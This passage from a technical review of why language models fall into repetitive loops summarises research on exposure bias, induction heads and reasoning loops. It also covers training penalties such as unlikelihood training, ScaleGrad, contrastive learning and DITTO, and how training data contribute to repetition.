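A low training loss does not rule out this drift. Braverman and colleagues prove a limit on the drift, but the limit loosens as the text gets longer. If a model's loss is 0.001 nats per token above the minimum, the excess adds up to 1 nat over 1,000 tokens, and the limit no longer guarantees anything. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, cite the measured drift as evidence that a model can predict single tokens well and still diverge from human text over a whole passage.

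Making models larger has not solved the problem. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) tested four families of models with up to 72 billion parameters, on outputs of up to 1,024 tokens, and entropy rose in all of them. Larger models did somewhat better on code but hardly better on Wikipedia articles or stories.

Their explanation concerns rare words. Suppose a model goes off course whenever it writes a token that it saw only once in training. With m training tokens, the probability of writing such a token is proportional to

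m^(1/α − 1)

where α measures how steeply word frequencies fall from common words to rare ones. In ordinary text α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and more data hardly helps, because a larger dataset always contains new rare words. With an exponent of −0.1, reducing the error to a tenth would take ten billion times as much data. In code, where α is about 1.5, a thousand times as much would be enough. The exponents that Cao and colleagues measured in real models were about −0.05 for text and −0.3 for code, which fits the theory, although they tested only three datasets.

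This drift differs from looping. Cao and colleagues note that text seems incoherent when its entropy is too high and repetitive when it is too low. Lowering the temperature reduces entropy, as does training a model to follow instructions, which helps explain how chat models can write long, coherent answers. Both also raise the loss on human text, and the largest instruction-trained models ended up with too little entropy.

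### How much do the errors matter?

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, argue that researchers have overestimated exposure bias. They gave a model the first 20 words of a Wikipedia passage, followed by 20 to 60 more words from either the real article or the model. The model then wrote another 20 words. If exposure bias were serious, it should have written much better after the real text than after its own.

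It made only a small difference whether the model continued real text or its own output. Automatic quality scores changed by about 1% or less. When the preceding passage was 60 words long, human raters gave the new text an average quality score of 3.61 out of 5 if the passage was real and 3.59 if the model had written it. For consistency with the passage, the scores were 3.93 and 3.80. Neither gap clearly grew with the length of the passage.

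He and colleagues also shuffled the words of the real passages. The model's BLEU score was 6% to 10% higher after intact passages than after shuffled ones, but the difference shrank as the model kept writing. They call this ability to recover from a damaged context self-recovery. They also argue that cross-entropy training tends to protect a model from its own output, because the model learns common contexts best and is also most likely to write them.

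Arora and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from longer texts. They had the smallest GPT-2 model continue Wikipedia passages up to a total of 512 tokens, using a version of GPT-2 with further training on Wikipedia as a substitute for the true distribution. They then calculated how far the total error exceeded the lower limit, Tε:

| Decoding method | Excess error | seq-rep-4 |
|---|---|---|
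| Greedy | 61% | 0.899 |
| Beam search, 5 partial texts | 70% | 0.809 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.94 | 49% | 0.222 |
| Pure sampling | 39% | 0.188 |
| Top-k, k = 100 | 35% | 0.169 |
| Temperature 1.2 | 25% | 0.156 |

The excess error grew almost in proportion to length, so errors did accumulate. Perplexity hardly reflected this. Its correlation with the error per token was 0.9997 on human contexts but only 0.40 on the model's own contexts. With beam search, the total error at 512 tokens was 1.7 times the lower limit, far below the worst case of 512 times.

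The two studies disagree partly because they tested different conditions. He and colleagues used short texts and random sampling, while Arora and colleagues found the largest errors with greedy decoding and beam search. These methods also produced the most repetition, which Arora and colleagues attribute to accumulated error because the decoding method does not change a model's error on human contexts. But greedy decoding can make even a perfect model repeat itself, as in the earlier example of the ten a's. A loop also creates contexts unlike human text, in which the two models may disagree more, so the loops could be causing some of the excess error.

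### Scheduled sampling

Bengio and colleagues proposed an early remedy, scheduled sampling, which lets a model practice on its own output during training. For each token in a reference, the training program:

1. decides at random whether the model will see the reference token or one that the model predicted itself;
2. adds the chosen token to the context;
3. trains the model to predict the next reference token from that context.

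At first the program nearly always uses the reference token, because an untrained model's predictions are useless. It then gradually uses the model's own predictions more often.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a network that writes captions for photographs:

| Words in the training context | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Reference words only | 28.8 |
| Reference words and the model's own (scheduled sampling) | 30.6 |
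| Reference words and random vocabulary words | 29.2 |
| The model's own words only | 11.2 |

Random words also helped a little, so part of the gain may come simply from training with imperfect contexts. Scheduled sampling contributed to the team's winning entry in a 2015 captioning competition.

Huszár (2015) objects in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* that scheduled sampling teaches the wrong probabilities. When the model's word replaces the reference word in the context, the target is still the next word of the reference, which may no longer fit. In the earlier example, "Thank you" is translated into German as "Danke schön" half the time and "Vielen Dank" the other half. If the reference is "Vielen Dank" and the model's first word is "Danke", scheduled sampling trains the model to write "Dank" after "Danke".

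If the program keeps half of the reference words, the loss is lowest when "Dank" has a probability of 25% after "Danke", although the correct probability is zero. If it keeps none, the loss is lowest at 50%, and the left-to-right model produces the same mixtures as a parallel model. In general, the method pushes a model to learn which words are common at each position and to ignore the words before them. The loss is therefore not strictly proper, and more data would not lead to the right distribution. Huszár suggests that scheduled sampling may have worked in practice because training stopped before it reached this flawed minimum. *Professor Forcing* (2016), which proposes a different training method, repeats the objection.

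Scheduled sampling can also slow training. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) points out that the model has to generate its training contexts one token at a time, which gives up the main advantage of teacher forcing. The method did not noticeably slow training for Bengio and colleagues, because their network was of an older type that reads text one token at a time anyway.

Later methods avoid mismatched targets. Gao and colleagues, for example, let their model choose a sequence of tools, then train it to match a teacher model's predictions for that same sequence.

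### One repetition makes the next more likely

*Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) studies why a model repeats the same sentence, which rising entropy does not explain. It compares the probability of the same word with and without an earlier copy of its sentence. For example, it would compare the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love".

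Researchers took 1,000 sentences from books, 1,000 from Wikipedia and 1,000 strings of random words, and repeated each one 100 times. They fed these texts to a model with 750 million parameters and recorded the probability of every token in each copy. Because they supplied the repetitions, the results did not depend on whether the model would have started a loop on its own.

A single earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of its tokens. The average probability kept rising with further copies until it leveled off. More and more tokens also became the model's top choice, so greedy decoding would have continued the repetition. Xu and colleagues call this the self-reinforcement effect.

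The effect was stronger for sentences that were more probable initially. The probabilities of real sentences rose faster than those of random strings, and among the Wikipedia sentences, those that started with the highest probabilities also reached the highest probabilities. This makes greedy decoding especially prone to loops, because it chooses probable words from the start and always takes the top-ranked word as the repetition grows stronger.

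Sampling can break the loop, but this becomes less likely as the probabilities of the repeated tokens rise. For a ten-token sentence, the chance of leaving the loop during each repetition falls from 65% when every token has a probability of 0.9 to 1% when every token has a probability of 0.999.

Random strings with no meaning or grammar also became more probable when repeated. A sentence therefore does not have to be plausible for the model to repeat it. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model has learned a shortcut of copying whatever followed the same words earlier in the text.

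Copying is often the right prediction, since names and set phrases recur in human writing. But people rarely write the same sentence twice in a row, and only about 0.02% of sentences in the model's training corpus are such repeats. Cross-entropy training therefore gives a model many examples that teach it to copy but few that teach it when to stop. Xu and colleagues later used artificially repeated sentences to train a model against looping.

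### The circuits that copy

Researchers have found parts of networks that do this kind of copying. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, components called attention heads pass information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. For example, after the sequence A B C A B, it raises the probability of C.

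As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, an induction head needs help from another head in an earlier layer. In "I love oranges. I love", the two work as follows:

1. The earlier head adds information to the position of "oranges" recording that the word before it was "love".
2. At the second "love", the induction head looks for a position with that record and finds "oranges".
3. It raises the probability of "oranges" as the next word.

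The process depends only on matching words, which would explain why random strings also become more probable. In small models that consist only of attention layers, removing induction heads weakens the models' ability to learn from patterns in the context. Larger models use more complicated versions of the mechanism. Aoyama and Wilcox found that the frequency of repeated word pairs in the training text determines whether induction heads form, according to *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026).

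Several studies connect induction heads to loops. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a theory that loops occur when induction heads far outweigh the other heads in a model's output, causing the entropy of the next token to collapse. It also reports that certain neurons later in the network amplify the copying signal.

Changing a network's activity provides more direct evidence. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) identifies patterns of activity associated with repetition in three models with up to 8 billion parameters. Switching these patterns on made the models repeat themselves, and switching them off reduced repetition. This shows that the patterns can cause repetition, but not that they start it in ordinary use.

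Copying may take over only after a loop has begun. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave Pythia models the first 50 characters of 16,000 human sentences. With greedy decoding, 82% of the outputs became repetitive. They then showed the models two copies of each repeated passage, so that they produced the same loop by copying, and compared the models' internal activity during the original and copied loops.

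Two attention heads in the 1.4-billion-parameter model supported repetition both in natural loops and when the model was copying from the prompt. In natural loops, they peaked only around the second repetition, when the text already contained two copies to match. Many other heads also contributed a little to the natural loops, while some heads worked against the repetition during copying. The model's confidence was high from the start in natural loops but low at first during copying.

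These results suggest that many loops start for a reason other than copying, such as a step that is hard to learn, and that copying then reinforces them. The evidence is indirect because Mahaut and Franzon estimated how much each attention head favored the next repeated token but did not test the effect of removing heads.

### Before and during a reasoning loop

A reasoning model can repeat the same reasoning before it repeats any exact words. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan and colleagues examined the internal workings of two reasoning models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to see how loops of sentences ("statement loops") and loops of digits ("numerical loops") arise.

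To follow a statement loop, researchers sorted the model's sentences into 200 groups by the network's internal activity. In the example they show, the model began to cycle through the same few groups well before its wording repeated, expressing the same ideas in different sentences.

Duan and colleagues also compared the use of words such as "But" and "Wait" in 50 responses that looped and 50 that did not. Just before a loop, these words became unusually frequent and received an unusually large share of the model's attention. They conclude that this shift in attention helps trigger the loop. The shift could also be a symptom, since a model that can't solve a problem will write "But" and "Wait" more often, and more of these words can receive more attention in total.

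Numerical loops, by contrast, tend to start in long calculations whose correct digits repeat. The repeated digits soon fill the recent context, and the model continues the pattern.

Once either kind of loop begins, the model's entropy falls almost to zero. In statement loops, the network's internal activity also becomes nearly identical from one repetition to the next. According to Duan and colleagues, loops persist because these models direct most of their attention to the first few tokens and the most recent ones. In a loop, the recent tokens are all repetitions, so the model has little basis for predicting anything else.

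Some loops can be predicted from their early signs. Duan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognize the internal activity typical of statement loops, and raised an alarm when its score stayed high over several sentences. Across eight models, this method caught 64% to 76% of loops before the text began to repeat, an average of 37 to 51 sentences in advance. It also raised false alarms in 24% to 34% of normal responses.

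That rate would be a problem in ordinary use, because loops are much rarer there than in the test, where half the responses looped. If 5% of responses looped, even a detector that caught 74% of the loops and raised false alarms on 24% of the normal responses would be right in only about one of every seven alarms.

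## Penalising repeated words during training

A penalty applied only at decoding leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Developers can change those probabilities by adding a second term to the cross-entropy loss. This term grows as the model gives more probability to an unwanted token. Welleck and colleagues introduced the best-known method of this kind, unlikelihood training.

Part of their evidence comes from errors the model makes even when the context is human text. The word their cross-entropy model ranked first had already appeared in the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the words the human writers chose. The top-ranked words also came from a smaller vocabulary, about 11,600 different words against 18,900. But even a perfect model would show some of this gap, because the most probable word is usually a common one that has already appeared.

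### The unlikelihood loss

At each position, the training program lists negative candidates, meaning tokens that the model should not write there. The loss is

Loss = −log p(correct token) − α × [sum of log(1 − p(c)) over the candidates c]

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy, and α sets the strength of the penalty. For a single candidate c, −ln(1 − p(c)) is 0.11 when the model gives c a probability of 0.1, 0.69 at 0.5 and 2.30 at 0.9.

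The candidates are all the tokens that occur earlier in the text, except the correct next one. If a text reads "I love oranges. I love" and continues with "apples", the candidates are "I", "love", "oranges" and the period. If it continues with "oranges", that word is not a candidate. Common words occur in most contexts, so the penalty also makes the model less likely to overuse them.

In each training step, cross-entropy pushes the correct token's score up and every other token's score down, in proportion to its probability. With α at 1 and a single candidate, the penalty doubles the downward push on the candidate and shares out a matching upward push among all the other tokens. For example:

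| Token | Probability | Push from cross-entropy | Push with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct word | 0.2 | +0.8 | +1.1 |
| Repeated word | 0.6 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| All other words together | 0.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 |

Once the candidate's probability exceeds 0.5, as it does here, even wrong words rise if they are not candidates.

### Penalizing the model's own continuations

This token-level penalty acts only on human contexts, where loops are very rare. Welleck and colleagues therefore added a sequence-level version:

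1. Give the model 50 words of human text and let it continue for 100 words with greedy decoding.
2. Find every word in the continuation that belongs to a run of words the model has already written.
3. Add −log(1 − p) to the loss for each of those words, where p is the probability the model gave it.

The continuation has no reference text, so this loss lowers the probability of repeated words without favoring any particular replacement. About half of the updates used the original token-level loss to preserve the model's ability to predict human text. The procedure took 1,500 updates, after initial training of up to 150,000.

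Repetition, measured by seq-rep-4, fell sharply on Wikipedia text:

| Training | Greedy decoding | Beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.442 | 0.523 | 25.64 |
| Token-level penalty | 0.283 | 0.336 | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level penalty | 0.137 | 0.019 | 25.42 |
| Both penalties | 0.058 | 0.013 | 26.72 |

Human text scored 0.006. After the passage ending in "We're going in", the model trained with both penalties described an admiral's orders to his ships and no longer repeated "We're going to crash". The sequence-level penalty also worked on a ready-made GPT-2 model, reducing its score from 0.506 to 0.042.

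The sequence-level penalty alone improved perplexity only slightly, but it removed nearly all repetition under beam search. Welleck and colleagues conclude that the likelihood objective does not constrain a model enough, since two models with the same perplexity can generate very different text. Perplexity is measured only on human-written contexts, while the extra training mainly targeted contexts the model had generated.

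Human judges also preferred text from the model with both penalties. Crowdworkers chose the more natural of two continuations. With beam search, they preferred this model to the cross-entropy model in 82% of comparisons. Their preference was weaker, and not statistically significant, when the cross-entropy model used nucleus sampling (59%) or a rule against repeating any four-word run (60%). A smaller group of language researchers showed a stronger preference in these last two comparisons (83% and 74%).

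### Changing which tokens training pushes

Lin, Han and Joty (2021) argue in *Straight to the Gradient* that unlikelihood training can lower the correct word's probability when a repeated word has a probability above 0.5. In the example above, the upward push on the correct word instead grows from 0.8 to 1.1. Their argument assumes that training minimises the gradient, but training follows the gradient to minimise the loss.

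ScaleGrad changes the probabilities used in the cross-entropy loss instead of adding a separate penalty. It multiplies the probability of every word not yet used in the text by a constant γ, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. With γ = 0.2, if a new word and a repeated word each have a probability of 0.5, the new word drops to 0.17 and the repeated word rises to 0.83. The upward push on the correct word therefore grows from 0.5 to 0.83 if that word is new and shrinks to 0.17 if it is repeated. The trained model writes with its unscaled probabilities, which now favor new words. In a test with GPT-2 and greedy decoding, ScaleGrad reduced the share of repeated three-word runs from 42.4% to 14.3%, compared with 29.1% for the token-level unlikelihood penalty. Perplexity rose from 13.2 to 14.2, compared with 16.1 for unlikelihood.

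Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, instead compare the correct token directly with earlier ones. If s(w) is a token's score before softmax, their method, contrastive token learning, adds this term to cross-entropy:

log(1 + [sum of exp(s(c) − s(correct token)) over recent tokens c])

The term raises the correct token's score, lowers the scores of recent tokens, and leaves the scores of all other tokens unchanged. In the main test, it covered only the last 60 tokens and counted a token once for each time it occurred among them. With greedy decoding, the share of repeated four-token runs in GPT-2's output fell from 50.9% to 0.8%, slightly below the 1.1% in human text.

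Both unlikelihood penalties together reduced repetition only to 14.4% in the same test. A higher learning rate could remove more repetition, but the model then often wrote ungrammatical text that repeated single words. Jiang and colleagues found that this model predicted almost every word late in a text with low confidence, and attribute this to a penalty that only lowers the probability of repeated words.

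Contrastive training also has drawbacks. Perplexity barely changed on passages of 512 tokens, but on passages of 50 tokens it rose from 26 to 64, while the models trained with other losses stayed below 33. Judges found the contrastive model's text about as free of repetition as human text, but they preferred the human text overall in 67% of comparisons and the model's in 27%. The model's text can also contain factual errors, such as a continuation in which Henry VIII grants permission for a building project in the year 758.

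### What a blanket penalty costs

Like penalties applied at decoding, training penalties can discourage necessary repetition as well as loops. In the test by Jiang and colleagues, about 30% of the words in human passages had already appeared in the same passage, compared with 22% in the contrastive model's passages. The training had therefore also removed some normal repetition.

Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of legitimate repeats even when the model learns perfectly. Suppose a name has already appeared in a text. It comes next with true probability q, and otherwise a new word does. The name is a negative candidate only when the new word is correct. If the model gives the name a probability of p and α is 1, the part of the average loss that depends on p is

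−q ln p − 2(1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The loss is lowest at p = q/(2 − q), not at p = q:

| True probability of the name | Probability that minimizes the loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 |

The loss is therefore not strictly proper. If the name has a true probability of 0.6 and there is only one alternative, greedy decoding wrongly chooses the alternative. ScaleGrad has a similar bias. With γ at 0.2, a perfectly trained model ranks a repeated word above a new one only if the repeated word is more than five times as likely.

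However, the table also shows that a word can still be repeated when the context makes it nearly certain, as with many closing brackets in code. Penalties applied only at decoding cannot adapt to context like this. In *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, Hollows (2026) found that a common penalty setting reduced the share of valid output in JSON, a data format full of required punctuation, from 97% to 23%. Lazaridis and colleagues raise the same concern about Rust programs, which reuse commands such as "println!", although the larger of the two models they tested wrote undamaged code at every setting. A training penalty might do less harm to code, but the experiments with unlikelihood, ScaleGrad and contrastive training used encyclopedia articles, summaries, captions and dialogue.

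Developers can also weaken copying without penalizing any token. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes HAPAX, which leaves a token out of the cross-entropy loss if an induction head could have predicted it by copying from earlier in the text. This excluded 31.7% of the training tokens. According to *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, HAPAX models copied 66% less text word for word but outperformed ordinary models on 13 of 21 tasks that required learning a more abstract pattern from examples. A model can therefore copy less without becoming worse at learning from its context, although the main comparison used one training run per method.

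### Penalizing only repeated sentences

Xu and colleagues, who found that a sentence becomes more probable each time it is repeated, designed a penalty that targets this effect and tries to spare useful repetition. Their method, DITTO, takes a sentence from the training text and repeats it until it fills the model's input. If pₙ is the probability of a word in the nth repetition and pₙ₋₁ its probability in the previous copy, the loss for that word is

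Loss = −log(1 − |pₙ − λpₙ₋₁|)

The loss is zero when pₙ equals λ times pₙ₋₁. With λ at 0.5, a word's probability of 0.4 in the first copy should fall to 0.2 in the second and 0.1 in the third. Training treats pₙ₋₁ as a fixed number, so the model cannot reduce the loss by raising the earlier probability. Half of the updates use this loss and half use cross-entropy on normal text, which still rewards the model for repeating names and set phrases where people repeat them.

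Xu and colleagues compared the methods using greedy decoding on Wikipedia text. MAUVE measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human writing, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Training | MAUVE | Perplexity | Repeated four-word runs | Repeated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.34 | 25.68 | 44.2% | 14.5% |
| Unlikelihood, token level | 0.57 | 26.98 | 28.3% | 7.4% |
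| Unlikelihood, both levels | 0.48 | 25.95 | 7.6% | 0.05% |
| ScaleGrad | 0.74 | 25.84 | 23.0% | 5.2% |
| DITTO | 0.77 | 24.33 | 22.0% | 2.9% |

Unlikelihood training at both levels removed the most repetition, but the resulting text often had little to do with the opening passage. Human judges preferred DITTO's text to that of unlikelihood training in 65% of comparisons, and to that of cross-entropy training in 84%. DITTO was also the only method to improve perplexity, perhaps because the model learned to distinguish useful from useless repetition. Its additional cross-entropy training may also have helped.

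DITTO also reversed the effect it was designed to stop, in which a sentence's words become more probable each time the sentence is repeated. When the researchers fed the trained model a repeated sentence, the probability of its words fell rapidly from one copy to the next. The probability still rose in models trained with unlikelihood or ScaleGrad.

The differences were much smaller with nucleus sampling, where cross-entropy scored 0.94 on MAUVE and DITTO 0.96. The best penalty strength also depends on the task. For news summaries, where the source limits what the model can write, Xu and colleagues used a much milder penalty, with λ at 0.9. It only slightly increased the summaries' overlap with human-written ones.

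### Narrower penalties in newer models

Recent work on larger models mostly penalizes specific failures instead of every word that has already appeared. In *Learning When to Continue and When to Stop*, He, Yi and colleagues (2026) applied unlikelihood training to Qwen3 models that solve mathematics problems. They collected answers in which the same passage appeared at least three times and penalized only the third occurrence, in the context where the model had written it, so the same words remain acceptable elsewhere.

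They added this penalty to a method in which a model learns from a copy of itself that can see the solutions. In the 1.7-billion-parameter version, the share of answers that reached the length limit fell from 7.55% to 2.92%, while accuracy rose slightly, from 23.0% to 23.7%. Another loss, which taught the model when to stop, raised accuracy to 27.8% but left 4.77% of answers at the limit. Taking the penalized passages from a model that had already been trained this way reduced that share to 3.50% and raised accuracy to 28.4%. The penalty therefore seems to work better when its examples match the failures that the training produces.

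Liquid AI penalizes only the token that begins the first repeat in each loop, and raises the scores of up to 20 alternatives at that position. This reduced looping from 10.2% to 1.4% of responses in an early version of its LFM2.5-2.6B model, and from 22.9% to 1% in Qwen3.5-4B with greedy decoding. But suppressing common loop openers such as "Wait" and "So" too strongly makes the model reason worse, so the company limits how often they appear among the penalized tokens. It also stops training early, once the alternatives outrank the penalized token in 35% of examples, because longer training often created new loops.

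Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) introduced the technique in *Antislop* to reduce phrases that a model overuses across many separate texts. In stories by Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the name "Elara" appeared about 85,000 times as often as in human writing. When the model is about to write "Elara" after "Princess", the training lowers the score of "Elara", raises the scores of names such as "Nadia" and "Freya", and keeps the scores of all other tokens close to their original values.

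This removed 83% to 92% of the unwanted phrases and kept writing quality within 1% of the original. Direct preference optimization, a more common way to train a model on preferred and rejected text, removed 80% to 82% and lowered quality by 6 to 15 points out of 100. Banning tokens during decoding hurt quality far more, reducing it to 28 points when the list contained 8,000 phrases. If the vocabulary splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", for example, banning the first token also blocks every other word that begins with "cat".

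Some models cannot be trained successfully with reinforcement learning unless repetition is penalised. *AdaThink-Med* (2025) describes training models to adjust the length of their reasoning about medical questions. Without a penalty on repeated phrases, Llama 3.1 8B repeated itself until it reached the limit of 1,024 tokens, and its accuracy was 13.3%. With the penalty, its answers averaged 64 tokens and its accuracy was 55.6%. Qwen2.5 models did not need the penalty.

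## Whether the data, the loss or the network causes repetition

Unlikelihood training and similar penalties reduce repetition, but this does not show what causes it. Researchers have blamed the training text, the cross-entropy loss, and the trained network.

### Words that many others lead to

Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, blame language itself. They treat a text generator as a Markov chain, in which the next word depends only on the current one. Its probabilities form a table M, with a row for each current word and a column for each possible next word. The diagonal of the power Mᵏ gives each word's probability of coming up again exactly k steps later. From this they define the average repetition probability:

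R = tr(M²)/s + tr(M⁴)/s² + tr(M⁶)/s³ + …

Here tr is the sum of a table's diagonal entries, and s is the average number of different words that can follow a word. The powers are even because a repetition goes around the same loop twice, and dividing by s accounts for the many routes a loop can take. Despite its name, R is not a true probability and can exceed 1.

Suppose a language has only three words, and the text ends with probability 0.1 after each of them. The remaining 0.9 can be divided evenly or unevenly:

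| Current word | Next word, even chain | Next word, uneven chain |
|---|---|---|
| A | B 0.45, C 0.45 | B 0.45, C 0.45 |
| B | A 0.45, C 0.45 | A 0.8, C 0.1 |
| C | A 0.45, B 0.45 | A 0.8, B 0.1 |

The inflow of a word is the sum of the probabilities with which other words lead to it. From the even chain to the uneven one, A's inflow rises from 0.9 to 1.6 and R rises from 0.91 to 1.16. Once the text reaches A, the chance that it immediately goes around the same two-word loop twice, as in "A B A B A", rises from 8% to 26%.

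Fu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an upper limit on R rises as inflow increases. Their remedy, rebalanced encoding, merges pairs such as "involved in" into single tokens, so that fewer words lead to "in". In a translation test, the share of output in repeated runs of two or more tokens fell from 5.1% to 4.2%, while BLEU hardly changed (35.2 and 35.0). More merging reduced the share to 2.2% but lowered BLEU to 33.5. In one sample, a language model trained this way still repeated a sentence about a battalion in Iraq four times, changing little except the month.

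People use the same high-inflow words as the Markov chain, but they avoid loops mostly by taking account of what they have already written, which the chain leaves out. Greedy decoding can also produce loops without high inflow. In a Markov chain, it always follows a given word with the same next word, so any text that doesn't end must eventually loop, including text from the even chain.

Fu and colleagues extend their result to ordinary models by assuming that each step's probabilities differ from the chain's by small, independent errors that average zero. The self-reinforcement effect breaks this assumption, because each repetition pushes the probabilities further in the same direction.

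### Training on more and less repetitive text

In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) tested the role of data. They sorted the texts in each of five datasets by their share of repeated two-word sequences, divided them into six parts with equal numbers of words, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Within every dataset, models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive text under greedy decoding. The output contained more than ten times as much repetition as the training text. However, sorting texts by repetition probably also separates them by subject and style, so this correlation does not isolate the effect of repetition.

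The same problem affects a test with Meta's Llama 2, which compared two training sets that differ in much more than repetition. Before further training, 47.8% of the two-token runs in the model's output were repeats. Training on a set of instructions and answers with little repetition (5.5%) reduced this to 15.1%, while training on a set made from Wikipedia with more repetition (10.3%) raised it to 54.1%.

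A third experiment kept the text the same. In repetition dropout, the training program finds phrases that occur more than once in a text and, with a probability of 0.6, hides all their occurrences from the network's attention. The network still has to predict every word, but it often can't do so by copying. As a control, Li and colleagues hid the same number of randomly chosen words. These are the shares of repeated four-token runs under greedy decoding:

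| Training | Wikipedia | Legal texts | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32.6% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Random words hidden | 22.7% | 27.8% | 52.3% |
| Repeated phrases hidden | 2.1% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
| Human text | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

Learning from repeated phrases therefore contributes greatly to loops, but it also helps the model predict text. Perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 22.0 to 28.3 with repetition dropout, compared with 23.5 when random words were hidden. Li and colleagues found that an ordinary GPT-2 uses earlier occurrences mainly to predict words tied to a text's subject, which human writers also repeat.

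Repetition dropout changes only the network's access to earlier words and keeps the training text and the words to predict the same, so it doesn't test the data alone. The result would be equally expected if copying circuits caused the loops, since the method gives those circuits less to learn from.

Li and colleagues also argue that loss penalties work because they penalize repetition in the data. They tested this with ScaleGrad, the method that makes training favor words not yet used:

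| Earlier words that ScaleGrad treats as used | Repeated four-token runs |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary cross-entropy) | 32.6% |
| All | 4.4% |
| Only those in repeated phrases (19% of words) | 6.9% |
| A random selection of the same size | 10.9% |

Penalizing only the repeated phrases reduced repetition almost as much as penalizing everything. But penalizing a random selection achieved about three quarters of the full reduction, so repetition in the data can explain only part of the effect. The evidence against inflow as the cause is stronger. Merging only the high-inflow pairs that recur within a text reduced repetition to 27.1%, slightly better than the 28.4% from merging all high-inflow pairs. Merging an equal number of random high-inflow pairs raised it to 37.6%.

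*KORMo* (2025) describes an open Korean reasoning model whose developers removed web texts that repeated word sequences excessively, because such texts can teach a model to repeat. *Circular Reasoning* points out that methods for detecting repeated wording miss loops in reasoning, where the same idea returns in different words.

### What a better loss can prove

Li and colleagues call the likelihood objective a superficial explanation for repetition, because repetition dropout nearly eliminated loops on Wikipedia text even though the model was still trained with cross-entropy. Welleck and colleagues had argued that the objective itself was at fault, partly because their penalties greatly reduced repetition without making perplexity much worse.

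Unlikelihood training and ScaleGrad would reduce repetition even in a model whose probabilities were already correct, so their success does not show that cross-entropy caused the repetition.

A fairer test replaces cross-entropy with another strictly proper loss, so that any difference in the output comes from the errors that remain after training. Shao and colleagues compared cross-entropy with the Brier score and the spherical score, which measures the angle between the predicted and true probabilities. Models trained from scratch learned fastest and produced the best translations and summaries with cross-entropy, perhaps because the other training settings had been chosen for it. But the new losses helped when they replaced cross-entropy late in training. When Shao and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B to follow instructions, for example, the Brier score raised its English–German BLEU from 25.4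 to 29.2.

The losses leave different errors because they penalize errors differently. If the probability of the correct word falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the cross-entropy loss rises by 4.6 nats, but the Brier loss rises by only a few hundredths on a scale from 0 to 2. The Brier score puts more weight on the likely words, which matter most in greedy decoding and beam search. In one of the translation models, BLEU rose during training with the new losses even as the likelihood of the reference translations fell.

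The choice of loss can thus affect text quality even if nothing is wrong with cross-entropy's minimum. Shao and colleagues did not measure repetition, so whether the choice of loss affects repetitive loops remains open.

### How training data shape the copying circuits

Induction heads, the attention heads that continue earlier patterns, are the main suspected cause of repetition inside the network. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a test on 100 texts generated by greedy decoding that contained repetition. Switching off the top 3% of induction heads from the point where the repetition began sharply reduced the number of repetitive outputs. But switching off more of them brought some repetition back, and switching off random heads also reduced it somewhat. The test shows that these heads influence repetition when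 the data and the loss are fixed, but it does not show why training produced them.

Part of the answer lies in the data. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained 60 small transformers on artificial text based on the word pairs in real web pages. They varied two properties of the text:

- **Frequency:** how often a word that was followed by B earlier in the text appears again.
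- **Reliability:** how often B then follows it again.

Induction heads formed only when frequency and reliability were high enough in combination, and reliability mattered more than twice as much. When the frequency was 0.1, for example, the heads formed at a reliability of 0.3 or more but not at 0.2 or less. When the reliability was 0.1, they did not form at any frequency. Aoyama and colleagues did not measure loops, but their results suggest that repetitive text could lead to them by training the network to copy.

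Training a model on the same documents many times has the opposite effect and can make it perform worse. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022) varied the share of training tokens that came from repeated documents between 3% and 90%. When the share was 10%, an intermediate number of repeats did the most damage. Repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times made a model with 800 million parameters perform almost like one with 340 million.

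Hernandez and colleagues suggest that memorizing the repeated documents uses up much of the network's capacity. Memorizing them can still lower the average cross-entropy, even if the model gets worse on the other documents. The larger model normally has a loss of about 2.0 nats per token, and one half its size has a loss of about 2.2. If the larger model's loss falls to zero on the repeated 10% but is no better than the smaller model's on the rest, its average loss is 0.9 × 2.2 = 1.98, slightly less than 2.0. The model doesn't memorize documents repeated very few times, and a tiny set repeated very often takes little capacity to memorize.

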